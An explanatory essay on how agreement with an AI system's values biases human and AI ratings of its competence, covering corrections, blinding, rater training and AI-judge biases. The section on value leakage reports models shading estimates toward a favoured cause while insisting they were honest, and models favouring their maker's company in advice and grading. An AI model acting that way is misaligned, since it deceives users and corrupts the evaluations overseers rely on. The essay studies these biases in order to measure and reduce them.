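Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test score should be the starting point for an inference about ability, not a direct measurement of it. The simplest theory treats a score as true ability plus random error. They add terms for influences that shift scores systematically, such as the wording of a question. Their terms describe the test and the AI system, but an evaluator can add similar ones for the rater:

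score = quality − rater's severity + premium × agreement + error

We can estimate how severe raters are relative to each other if they mark some of the same work. Suppose one rater gives A an 8 and B a 7.5, while another gives B a 6 and C a 6.5. The second rater marked B 1.5 points lower, so a severity model adds 1.5 to that rater's scores. This raises C's score to 8, the same as A's.

But the second rater may have marked B down by 0.4 because of its politics. If so, the rater's real severity is only 1.1, and C deserves 7.6. A model without an agreement term would count the penalty as severity and give C 0.4 points too many. To separate the penalty from severity, the evaluator needs the rater's scores for several chatbots with different values.

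Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts, estimates its raters' leanings from patterns in their ratings, without asking about their politics. Its statistical model gives each note a general helpfulness score and places each rater and each note on a scale. Raters tend to score notes higher when the rater's and note's positions have the same sign. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the raters' positions correspond closely to political ideology, with left-leaning raters on one side and right-leaning on the other.

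That study used the positions to compare notes written by an AI with notes written by people. Raters of every leaning rated the AI's notes more favourably, but the difference was largest among neutral raters and smallest among right-leaning ones. A simple average would not have shown this pattern. If only left-leaning raters had preferred the AI's notes, agreement would have been a more likely explanation.

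A chatbot leaderboard could use the same method to compensate for lacking political data, but it would need many ratings from each person. About 60% of Scale AI's users took part in three or fewer comparisons, too few to place them on a scale. LMArena's released data can link votes from one session, but none of its documented fields can identify the same voter in a later session. The scale would also reflect whatever divides raters most, which among Petrova and colleagues' participants might have been something related to age.

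### Correcting ratings with verified scores

Evaluators can avoid modelling the bias if they can check a random sample of the work. They collect ordinary ratings for everything, measure how far these differ from the verified scores in the sample, and correct the overall average by that amount:

corrected average = average of all ratings + average of (verified score − rating) in the sample

Suppose raters give a chatbot's 1,000 budget summaries an average of 7.4. An auditor checks 50 of them against the reports and finds that their ratings were 0.3 points too high on average. The corrected score is 7.1. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference* because the larger set of ratings often comes from an AI's predictions. The correction works whether the raters were too generous because of the chatbot's politics, its style or something else. It also preserves true halo, since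 a chatbot that does better work gets higher verified scores.

The main limitation is the number of verified scores. If the differences between ratings and verified scores have a standard deviation of one point, 50 verified scores give a margin of error of about ±0.28 points. That is too wide to detect the false gap of 0.1 in the earlier example. To compare two chatbots with a margin of error of 0.1 points, the auditor would need to check about 770 summaries from each.

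*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) applies the approach to many related tasks together. One case study examines how chatbots' answers to election questions change when the prompt mentions the user's race or party. It covers 72 tasks with 40 labelled answers each. Five people annotated each answer, for a total of 14,400 annotations.

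The study treats the average of the five annotators' scores as the correct score. That is reasonable for many purposes, but averaging would not remove extra credit for agreement if most of the annotators gave it. Checking for this bias requires a measure that doesn't depend on the annotators' general impression, such as the number of figures a summary states correctly.

The sample must also resemble the rest of the work. Evaluators can easily verify arithmetic or code, but Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that the premium is smallest where quality is hardest to dispute. A correction based on arithmetic or code would probably be too small for an essay on immigration.

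## How to design evaluations so that agreement matters less

Statistical corrections require information that evaluators often lack, such as the raters' politics or a set of verified scores, so it is usually easier to keep the bias out of the ratings. Evaluators can hide a system's values from raters or limit how much those values can affect a score.

### What raters hear beforehand

What people hear about an AI system before using it can still affect how they rate it afterwards. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, asked 162 Americans to do three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each participant first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use; for another third, a stronger model; and for the rest, a weaker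 one.

Participants rated the model's intelligence from 1 to 7, on scales such as incompetent to competent. Before the tasks, those who had read about a stronger model rated it 5.46 on average, and those who had read about a weaker one rated it 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. By the end, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them, but some of the gap remained.

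The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because Morabito and colleagues tested the gap before use and the changes afterwards, but not the final gap. Participants with low expectations also had better models on average, because nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect real differences in model quality.

The description participants read of a model had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which an AI judge scored. A small effect could have gone undetected, because the judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. Better models produced better work regardless of the description. The quality of the work did not predict how much a participant's opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when the model exceeded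 expectations and when participants became more confident about working with it.

These descriptions concerned ability, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT's politics also changed how persuasive people found it, so evaluators have reason to control what raters are told about both a system's ability and its values. They can describe every system in the same neutral words and ask raters what they expect before the rating begins. Raters may still be influenced by what they have already read about a well-known model, which evaluators can prevent only by hiding its name.

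### Hiding the model's name

Raters who don't know which model they are scoring can't reward or punish it for its maker's reputed politics. Much of the evidence on blinding comes from academic peer review, where reviewers don't always know who wrote a paper.

For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. When only Smith's name appeared on the paper, 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting it. With no name, 48% did, and with only Inoua's name, 65% did. Each group had just over 100 reviewers. Their invitations included neither name, so the names could not have affected who agreed to take part.

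Some of this difference could come from reasonable inference, since a laureate's papers are probably better than average. Blinding removes reasonable inferences along with bias, but that doesn't matter when the aim is to measure the quality of the work the rater can see.

A much larger trial shows that blinding can remove one difference and leave another. The journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned every research paper it received between 2019 and 2022 to review with or without the authors' names. According to the British Ecological Society (2023), the journal received 3,739 papers and sent 1,432 to reviewers. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) reports that first authors from countries that were richer or had higher English proficiency did much better than others when reviewers saw the names, but about equally well when they didn't. Blinding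 did not affect the differences between men's and women's results, so these probably had some cause other than reviewers seeing the names.

The paper also warns against making blinding optional, because the authors who benefit from being identified are the least likely to choose anonymity. An AI company with an admired brand would likewise have an incentive to keep its name visible, so a leaderboard should hide the names of all models or none.

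The best-known study of blinding, *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000), is less convincing. Goldin and Rouse examined records of orchestra auditions, some held with the musician behind a screen, and concluded that screens made women more likely to advance and be hired. Their 1997 working paper attributed 30% to 55% of the increase in women among new hires to the switch to screens. But in the published abstract, they acknowledge that some estimates have large standard errors and that one effect persistently goes the other way.

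*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, a critique of the study, finds no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions helped women. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in the magazine Reason, called the findings "not very impressive at all". Goldin defended the study in an interview with The Japan Times (2019), saying the researchers had paid particular attention to musicians who took both kinds of audition, since screens might attract different applicants. That comparison is sensible, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. The peer-review trials are better evidence because they assigned blinding at random.

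The screen did not hide the sound of footsteps, so some orchestras also laid carpet to keep the jury from telling men from women. Clues such as em dashes and first-person phrasing could similarly have identified AI models to GDPval's graders. Evaluators can standardise the formatting and delete any mention of a model's name. For example, if knowing the name adds 0.3 points to a like-minded rater's score, but only one such rater in five still recognises the model, the average gain falls to 0.06 points.

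Raters can still react to an opinion in the work itself, and an evaluator can't remove the opinion from an essay on immigration without changing the essay.

Evaluators can test whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the model and its politics after scoring its work. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) describes a computer science conference where most reviewers reported that they didn't know who the authors were and couldn't guess. The conference revealed the names after reviewers submitted their first reviews, then let them make changes. Evaluators of AI models could do the same and count only the first score. The changes would roughly measure how much the name matters, but would probably understate it because people may be reluctant to revise a score they have just given.

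### Choosing tasks and separating questions

Agreement can hardly affect the scores if raters don't know which model produced the work and the work reveals no values. A spreadsheet of invoices is therefore a safer test than a policy memo. Evaluators should also avoid asking people who have just discussed politics with a system to rate its other work.

A government office that wants help with policy memos will learn little from testing systems on a neutral task such as processing invoices. It could instead ask each system for one memo in favour of a policy and one against it, then assign the memos to raters at random. If half of each system's scores come from raters who agree with the memo, and agreement adds 0.3 points, every system gains 0.15 points on average and the ranking stays the same. This works only if each system is equally willing to argue both sides. If a system refuses to write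 one of the memos, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the refusal as a lack of competence.

Evaluators who want to measure both values and competence should use different raters for each. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) split their questions about chatbot responses among separate groups of raters. One group marked errors, another gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. Nobody could join more than one group.

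The people who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end. In almost every case, their scores correlated more closely with the errors than the independent group's scores did, so marking errors had influenced the overall scores. Similarly, judging whether a chatbot's politics are acceptable might influence how a rater then scores its competence.

Hosking and colleagues also found what looks like a halo effect in ratings of AI. As an attention check, they sometimes showed annotators a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither quality depends on the prompt. Instructions to judge each criterion separately where possible evidently didn't prevent this.

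### What overall scores miss

Hosking and colleagues compared raters' overall scores for 900 pieces of text, most of them by AI models, with ten kinds of error in those texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of text the user had supplied lowered it much less. Raters may have cared less about these errors, or they may have missed them because checking a claim takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

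A second experiment suggests that crowdworkers often missed factual errors. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error.

| Instructions to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
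|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, and the models are now very old. But newer research also finds that users' opinions can have little to do with the quality of a model's work. Morabito and colleagues found this with models up to GPT-5, and students in a study by Bo and colleagues rated two chatbots about equally helpful even though one had helped them far more.

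None of this research measured whether shared values affect how well raters spot errors. But raters who don't check the facts may rely on their general impression of the chatbot instead. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving raters the correct figures to compare with the chatbot's answers.

### Criteria and training

Written criteria help most when they leave little to interpretation, as the forensic experts' scores suggested. In Morabito and colleagues' study, people used detailed criteria to score a sample of the finished work. Their scores correlated at 0.39 when they compared an image with a target picture, but at only 0.23 when they judged made-up acronyms on qualities such as humour. Raters still have to rely on their own opinion to apply a criterion such as "how funny is it?"

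The people who write the criteria can also introduce their own values. If they reward a budget summary for discussing debt but not investment, even a careful rater will favour one political outlook. People with different politics could agree on the criteria before anyone sees the systems' work.

*Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters. It suggests that they might benefit from discussing and seeing examples of different levels of performance.

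*Frame-of-reference training* provides such examples. A trainer explains each quality on the rating form and describes good and poor work. Raters then score a practice case, compare their scores with experts' scores, and discuss the differences. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) cites two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One from 1994 found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, and one from 2012 found that it improved accuracy by 0.50.

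The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies. The training helped most with noticing what people had actually done and with differential accuracy, a measure of how well raters rank people on each separate skill. Leaderboard raters need to be able to do the same for chatbots.

Simply warning raters about the halo effect can make their ratings worse. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that training in common rating errors reduces those errors but sometimes also lowers accuracy. This may be because some good qualities really do occur together, which is called true halo. Raters who have learned to distrust similar scores might mark down a good programmer's clear documentation to make the scores differ. In the researchers' own experiment with 85 students, training about biases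 improved knowledge of biases, but the students whose ratings of an employee's tasks were closest to the experts' had taken a programme that combined several kinds of training.

Results in medicine are less encouraging. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial in which 44 surgeons took either a short or an intensive frame-of-reference course. Their accuracy was 80% with the short course and 88% with the intensive one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* found seven studies of general courses for examiners, but these barely evaluated the courses or recorded only participants' reactions.

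This research examined the accuracy of ratings, not the influence of shared values. Training could even spread a political bias, because it teaches raters to score as the experts do. If the experts all overrate a system they agree with, successful training will lead the raters to overrate it too.

### Checking ratings against results

Evaluators can compare ratings with results that don't depend on opinion. If code from two systems passes the same tests and raters still prefer the system whose values they share, the test results don't support that preference. Checking results can also reveal mistakes that raters of every political view missed. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

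For office work, an evaluator could randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without the AI and time both. If reports take 60 minutes without it and 48 with it, the AI saves 20% of the time, even if users believe it saves more. Asking users to estimate the saving would only produce another rating, which could be inflated by their agreement with the AI's values.

Such results cover only part of what makes work good. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, like the function for printing warnings in FrontierCode.

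Users' attitudes can also affect the results. In a study by Morabito and colleagues, participants invented acronyms with a model's help. Those with low expectations sent fewer and longer messages and relied less on the model's wording. This did not measurably change the quality of their work, but the researchers point out that trust matters more when people must decide whether to accept an AI's advice. A user who dislikes a chatbot's politics might ignore its correct advice and take longer to finish, which would reduce the measured time saving even though the chatbot was just as competent. To avoid this problem, evaluators should also test the chatbot's work without a user.

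### An experiment to measure the premium

None of these measures shows how much agreeing with an AI's values raises people's ratings of its competence on unrelated tasks. To find out, researchers could build on the earlier idea of showing the same budget summary to supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws.

The researchers would ask a large group of people for their views on gun laws, abortion and immigration, among questions on other subjects. A week or more later, they would invite people with clear views on at least one of these three issues to evaluate an unnamed AI assistant. Recording views in advance prevents the assistant from influencing them and makes it harder for raters to guess the purpose of the experiment.

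Each rater would read the assistant's short answer on an issue they care about. The researchers would have the same model write one answer on each side, matched for length and tone, and choose at random which one each rater sees. All raters would then score the same summary of a water utility's budget. The researchers would know how many of the summary's ten key figures were correct, and raters could check them against the original report. Raters would rate competence before answering any questions about trust or warmth.

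For gun laws, the main comparison would be

premium = ½ × [(supporters' average after the pro answer − supporters' average after the anti answer) + (opponents' average after the anti answer − opponents' average after the pro answer)]

Suppose supporters of stricter laws give the summary 7.3 when the assistant shares their view and 6.9 when it doesn't, while opponents give 6.8 and 6.4. Agreement raises the score by 0.4 points in both groups. The opponents' harsher marking doesn't affect this figure, because it lowers both of their scores equally.

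If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, a premium of 0.4 points is 0.2 standard deviations. That is half the size of the effect in Eder and colleagues' debates, and it is reasonable to plan for a smaller effect when the task has nothing to do with the opinion. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups gives

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The experiment would therefore need about 800 raters, half of whom would see an answer they agreed with. Its margin of error would be about ±0.14 standard deviations, so a result near zero would rule out all but a small premium.

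Unlike Marks and colleagues, researchers should include every rater in the main analysis, even those who can't later recall the assistant's opinion. This requires a larger sample. If a quarter of raters don't take in the opinion and agreement raises ratings among the rest by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect falls to 0.15, and the experiment needs about 700 raters per group to detect it.

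A third group could read an answer that takes no side, which would show whether agreement raises scores or disagreement lowers them. But if each effect made up half of the 0.2 gap, it would be only 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it would take nearly 1,600 raters per group, or about 4,700 in total.

Varying the quality of the summary would cost less. Half of the raters in each group could see a version with nine correct figures, and the other half a version with six. If the three extra correct figures raised scores by 1.2 points, a 0.4-point premium for agreement would equal the effect of one correct figure. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that the premium might depend on how easily raters can find fault with the summary. However, testing whether the premium was 0.2 standard deviations larger for the worse version would take over 3,000 raters.

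Raters might also give a low score to an assistant whose values they disagree with as a protest, without believing that its work was poor. To check, the researchers could ask raters to predict how many figures the assistant would get right in its next summary, and pay a bonus for accurate predictions. If agreement raised the predictions as well as the scores, raters would probably really believe that the like-minded assistant was more competent.

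Recruiting 800 expert programmers or auditors would be difficult, so each expert might instead rate two assistants, one that shares their view and one that doesn't. The researchers would randomly assign each assistant one of two different pieces of work of equal quality. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 across experts, about 200 experts would be enough to detect the same effect. But experts who see opposite opinions side by side are more likely to guess what the researchers are testing and adjust their scores to appear fair.

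## Whether AI judges avoid the bias

AI judges cost much less than hundreds of human raters. Although an AI judge has no party or vote, it acquires preferences in training, and experiments have found that these can affect the scores it gives. The biases found so far mostly concern which company or model an answer comes from. There is much less evidence on whether AI judges show the agreement premium by overrating work from systems that share their moral or political views.

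### How an AI judge reaches a score

An evaluator sends the judge a task, one or more answers, and instructions on what to reward and which scale to use. The judge then generates its verdict one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one. If the instructions are to reply with only "A" or "B", a single token decides the verdict. Judges often write out their reasoning first, and the verdict also depends on that reasoning.

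AI judges have an advantage over human raters because the evaluator can start a new session for every answer. A judge that scores the budget summary in a new session has no access to the chatbot's earlier answer on gun laws, whereas a person who has read that answer can't forget it on request. The evaluator can also rerun the same judge with one detail changed, which makes its biases easier to measure.

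AI judges' verdicts also vary between runs, which a single score doesn't show. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking which of two business models was better. The probability it gave that the first was better ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Averaging many runs reduces this random variation, but it can't remove a preference that affects every run.

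### Detecting a model's values in its answers

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) call it "value leakage" when a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. This is hard to detect from a single answer, because nobody knows what the model would have answered without those values. The researchers therefore asked models the same question many times and changed only a detail that should have made no difference.

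In one test, the user asked for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Other prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a donation, so a model that ignored the donation would favor the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

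Claude models often denied that the good cause influenced their estimates. In one case, an estimate below 40 million spots would help the good cause, and a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The model repeatedly wrote that it was giving its honest estimate. Qwen and Gemini models more often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. Nobody can exactly check an essay's score out of ten either, so a judge could adjust it in the same way.

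The researchers also measured the models' preferences directly, asking each model to rate 100 leisure activities, including hikes, hunting trips and political rallies, from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they asked it to choose randomly between two of the activities. GPT-5.5's choices correlated with its ratings at 0.82. The correlation fell only to 0.53 when the model could get a random number from a clock, because it often decided what the number meant after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

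Some models also favoured the company that made them. Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. In a third test, the user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and wanted research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no such preference in these tests, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google.

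These differences don't show which company's models are most biased. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, and kept tests partly because they worked on Claude. A model that shows no bias in a test may also have no preference about the outcome, so other values might still affect its answers.

### Grading answers under a company's name

Betley and colleagues also tested whether such preferences affect grading. They gave AI agents files of questions with four answers each and told them to pick the best answer to each. The agents included Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written every answer, but the files randomly attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An impartial judge would pick the answer attributed to each model about 25% of the time.

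Both agents preferred answers labeled with the names of the two more capable models, and somewhat favored names from their own company. On everyday requests, Claude Code chose "Claude Opus 3" more often than "GPT-4o", and Codex did the reverse. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and "GPT-4o" 26% of the time, while Codex chose the two about equally often. In head-to-head votes, odds of 37 to 26 would correspond to a gap of about 61 points on a leaderboard.

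Claude Code may have believed that Claude Opus 3 was the better model. To find out, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to predict how well each named model would do on each kind of task, on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked about each model in a separate session, with reasoning turned off, and repeated every question 100 times.

For everyday requests, both judges' choices contradicted their ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 rated GPT-4o above Claude Opus 3 but picked answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" more often. GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly higher but picked answers labelled "GPT-4o" more often. Beliefs about quality would have led each judge to favour the other company's label, so something else must have made them favour their own company's. For proofs, Claude Opus 4.7's ratings and choices both favoured Claude Opus 3, so its belief about quality could explain some or all of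 the 61 points.

This method has weaknesses. A quick guess about a model's ability may differ from the belief a judge relies on while reading an answer. GPT-5.4 showed no preference for OpenAI in the other tests, so Betley and colleagues think its result more likely has another explanation. An agent running a Qwen model favoured Anthropic's names even though no answer carried a Qwen name, so loyalty to its own maker can't explain that preference.

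A separate AI judge checked the agents' messages to users from 1,500 grading runs and found no mention that the names had affected the agents' choices. Telling the agents to load only the data "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment" removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, because they then didn't see the names. Hiding the names was more reliable than asking the agents to be fair, as it was with human raters.

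### Reputation and assigned roles

An AI judge can also favour text labelled with a rival model's name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts. All three then judged the 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

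When the posts had no names on them, each judge chose its own post as the best of three 45% to 50% of the time. When the posts carried their true names, Claude chose its own 60% of the time, but Gemini chose its own 11% of the time, down from 45%. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, Claude chose them 18% of the time. Regardless of who wrote a post, judges tended to choose it more often when it was labeled "Claude" and less often when it was labeled "Gemini".

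Gemini judged posts under its own name unfavorably, which suggests that the judges were responding to the models' reputations more than to loyalty. The posts also weren't about politics, so shared values are an unlikely explanation. The names shifted the choice of a winner by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12 points out of 100. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten titles.

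Famous supporters can have a similar effect. Camuffo and colleagues asked an AI model, acting as an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They then added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed "this model". Kazemi, a co-author of the paper, was meant to serve as an unknown name. Thiel's and Musk's names each shifted the result by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with Kazemi's.

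Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but some of it could be reasonable inference. A famous investor can bring a company money and attention, which might help it succeed. The bias would have been clearer if the famous names had changed the judge's opinion of how well the description was written. The experiment also used only one pair of business models.

Giving the judge a different role had a much larger effect. Its verdicts as an environmental activist differed by 69 percentage points from its verdicts as an investor, and by 85 from its verdicts as a company's founder. In every role, the researchers asked it which business was more likely to succeed. This suggests that a judge's outlook can change its assessment of something other than values. But the researchers asked it to answer "from your viewpoint" in that role, so the model may only have been playing a part. Evaluators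 who give a judge a role should check whether this changes the ranking.

### Self-preference and value agreement

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. It differs from value agreement because a judge may share values with another company's model, such as support for stricter gun laws, and may prefer its own style even in a text that expresses no values. But the two can overlap. A model that values caution highly might fill its medical advice with warnings, then rate other answers higher for including them. Part of what looks like self-preference could then be an agreement premium.

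Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that a judge gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer:

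rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own author

Both terms use the same answer, so a model doesn't count as biased just because it writes good answers. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The table shows four of the eight judges, along with the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) | Rivals it ranked below itself |
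|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges also ranked it about second on average. The gap was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did but ranked them much higher, which would happen if it scored all answers strictly.

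The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far judges promote their own answers. When a judge moves its own answer up, it must move others down, which worsens the ranks those answers get from "other judges" in the formula. If every judge promoted its own answer by about 1.07 places, the formula would give 1.22.

Showing the names on 200 of the questions reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges must therefore have been responding mostly to the answers themselves, perhaps to their style or the kinds of evidence they used. In Betley and colleagues' grading test, one model had written all the answers, so only the names differed. Hiding the names solved the problem there, but the test couldn't have found this kind of self-preference.

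*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found almost no such bias. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 450 conversations from 1 to 5 for behaviour such as honesty and resistance to manipulation. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjustment for how each judge used the scale, Claude's estimated bias towards Claude models was 0.01 points.

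Several differences in design could explain the contrast:

- Petrova and Burden tested only Claude for bias, whereas the largest biases in the medical study belonged to GPT models.
- Their judges could give two conversations the same score. Ansari and colleagues didn't allow ties, so even a slight preference could decide the order of two similar answers.
- Their judges had specific criteria for every conversation, such as not endorsing a risky financial decision. The medical judges had five general criteria, such as how useful an answer was, and removing these criteria made little difference to the bias.

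Both studies used other AI judges as the standard, so neither can detect a preference that all the judges share. If all three of Petrova and Burden's judges overrated the kind of behaviour that Claude models show, the result would still be close to zero.

### Separating bias from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on every criterion that applied. The same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers used a regression that, leaving out an adjustment for each criterion, is

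judge's score = leniency + *b* × human score + *s* × own answer + *f* × same family + error

"Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Same family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. For answers that people rated equally good, the coefficient *s* is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and *f* is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

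Suppose *b* is 0.8, *s* is 0.25, and leniency is zero. If people rate the judge's answer and a rival's answer both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the rival's 0.40. If people instead rate the judge's answer at 0.3 and the rival's at 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48. Anyone who saw only these last two scores would think the judge was being fair, although its bias is the same in both cases.

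GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. The biases were small, but so were the gaps between models, and a bonus of about 0.02 was as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, so the method is more useful than the particular results.

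The regression has the same form as the equation for the agreement premium. An evaluator who knew the judge's values could add a term for whether an answer came from a system that shared them, and so estimate whether agreement raised the score after accounting for quality, authorship and family. But the regression would still depend on human ratings to measure quality. It would miss the judge's political bias if the raters shared it and overrated the same answers, and it would overstate the judge's bias toward its own answers if those were better in ways that people missed.

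### When one score affects the next

AI judges can show something like a halo effect within a single answer. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, all in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts' scores. A model generates each token partly from the ones before it, so a high first score makes a high second score more likely.

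That result is now mainly of historical interest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 newer judges on essays and found average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between their scores for different traits. For trained human raters, the correlations on one set of essays were 0.54 to 0.74. Much of this correlation is true halo, meaning that essays strong on one trait tend to be strong on others.

The study therefore also estimated how strongly the scores still moved together after accounting for the quality of each essay and the severity of each rater. By this measure, the AI judges showed more halo than one group of human raters and about as much as another. But the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed those raters alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they included the AI judges in the analysis.

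Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking about each criterion in a separate request, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. The judge then can't see its earlier scores, but anything in the answer that biases the judge for or against it can still affect every score. For example, if a budget summary contains a remark about gun laws, every request would include that remark.

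### When a mixed panel helps

A panel of judges from different companies helps most when their biases point in different directions. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers raised it 2.94 places in its own rankings but only 0.37 in the average of all eight judges. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the effect fell from 0.32 places to 0.04. An evaluator could remove more of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining unearned advantage by leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own model family, if they also adjust for how strictly the other judges mark.

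A panel may be unnecessary when the judge can compare responses with a correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studied exam answers that AI judges marked with a detailed marking scheme. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the judges showed no bias towards models from their own families. Without the scheme, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Most of the scheme's benefit came from the official answer, which the medical judges didn't have.

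A 2026 study by José Pombal and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found self-preference in AI judges even with objective yes-or-no criteria. But AI judges seem to follow human opinion better when they have something definite to compare. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.58 for matching a target picture, but at only 0.16 for made-up acronyms.

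Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. In Saraf and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's correctly labelled posts got 0% of Claude's votes, 1% of ChatGPT's and 11% of its own, an average of about 4%. Without names, the average was about 21%. A panel of all three judges would therefore have kept most of the penalty for Gemini's name.

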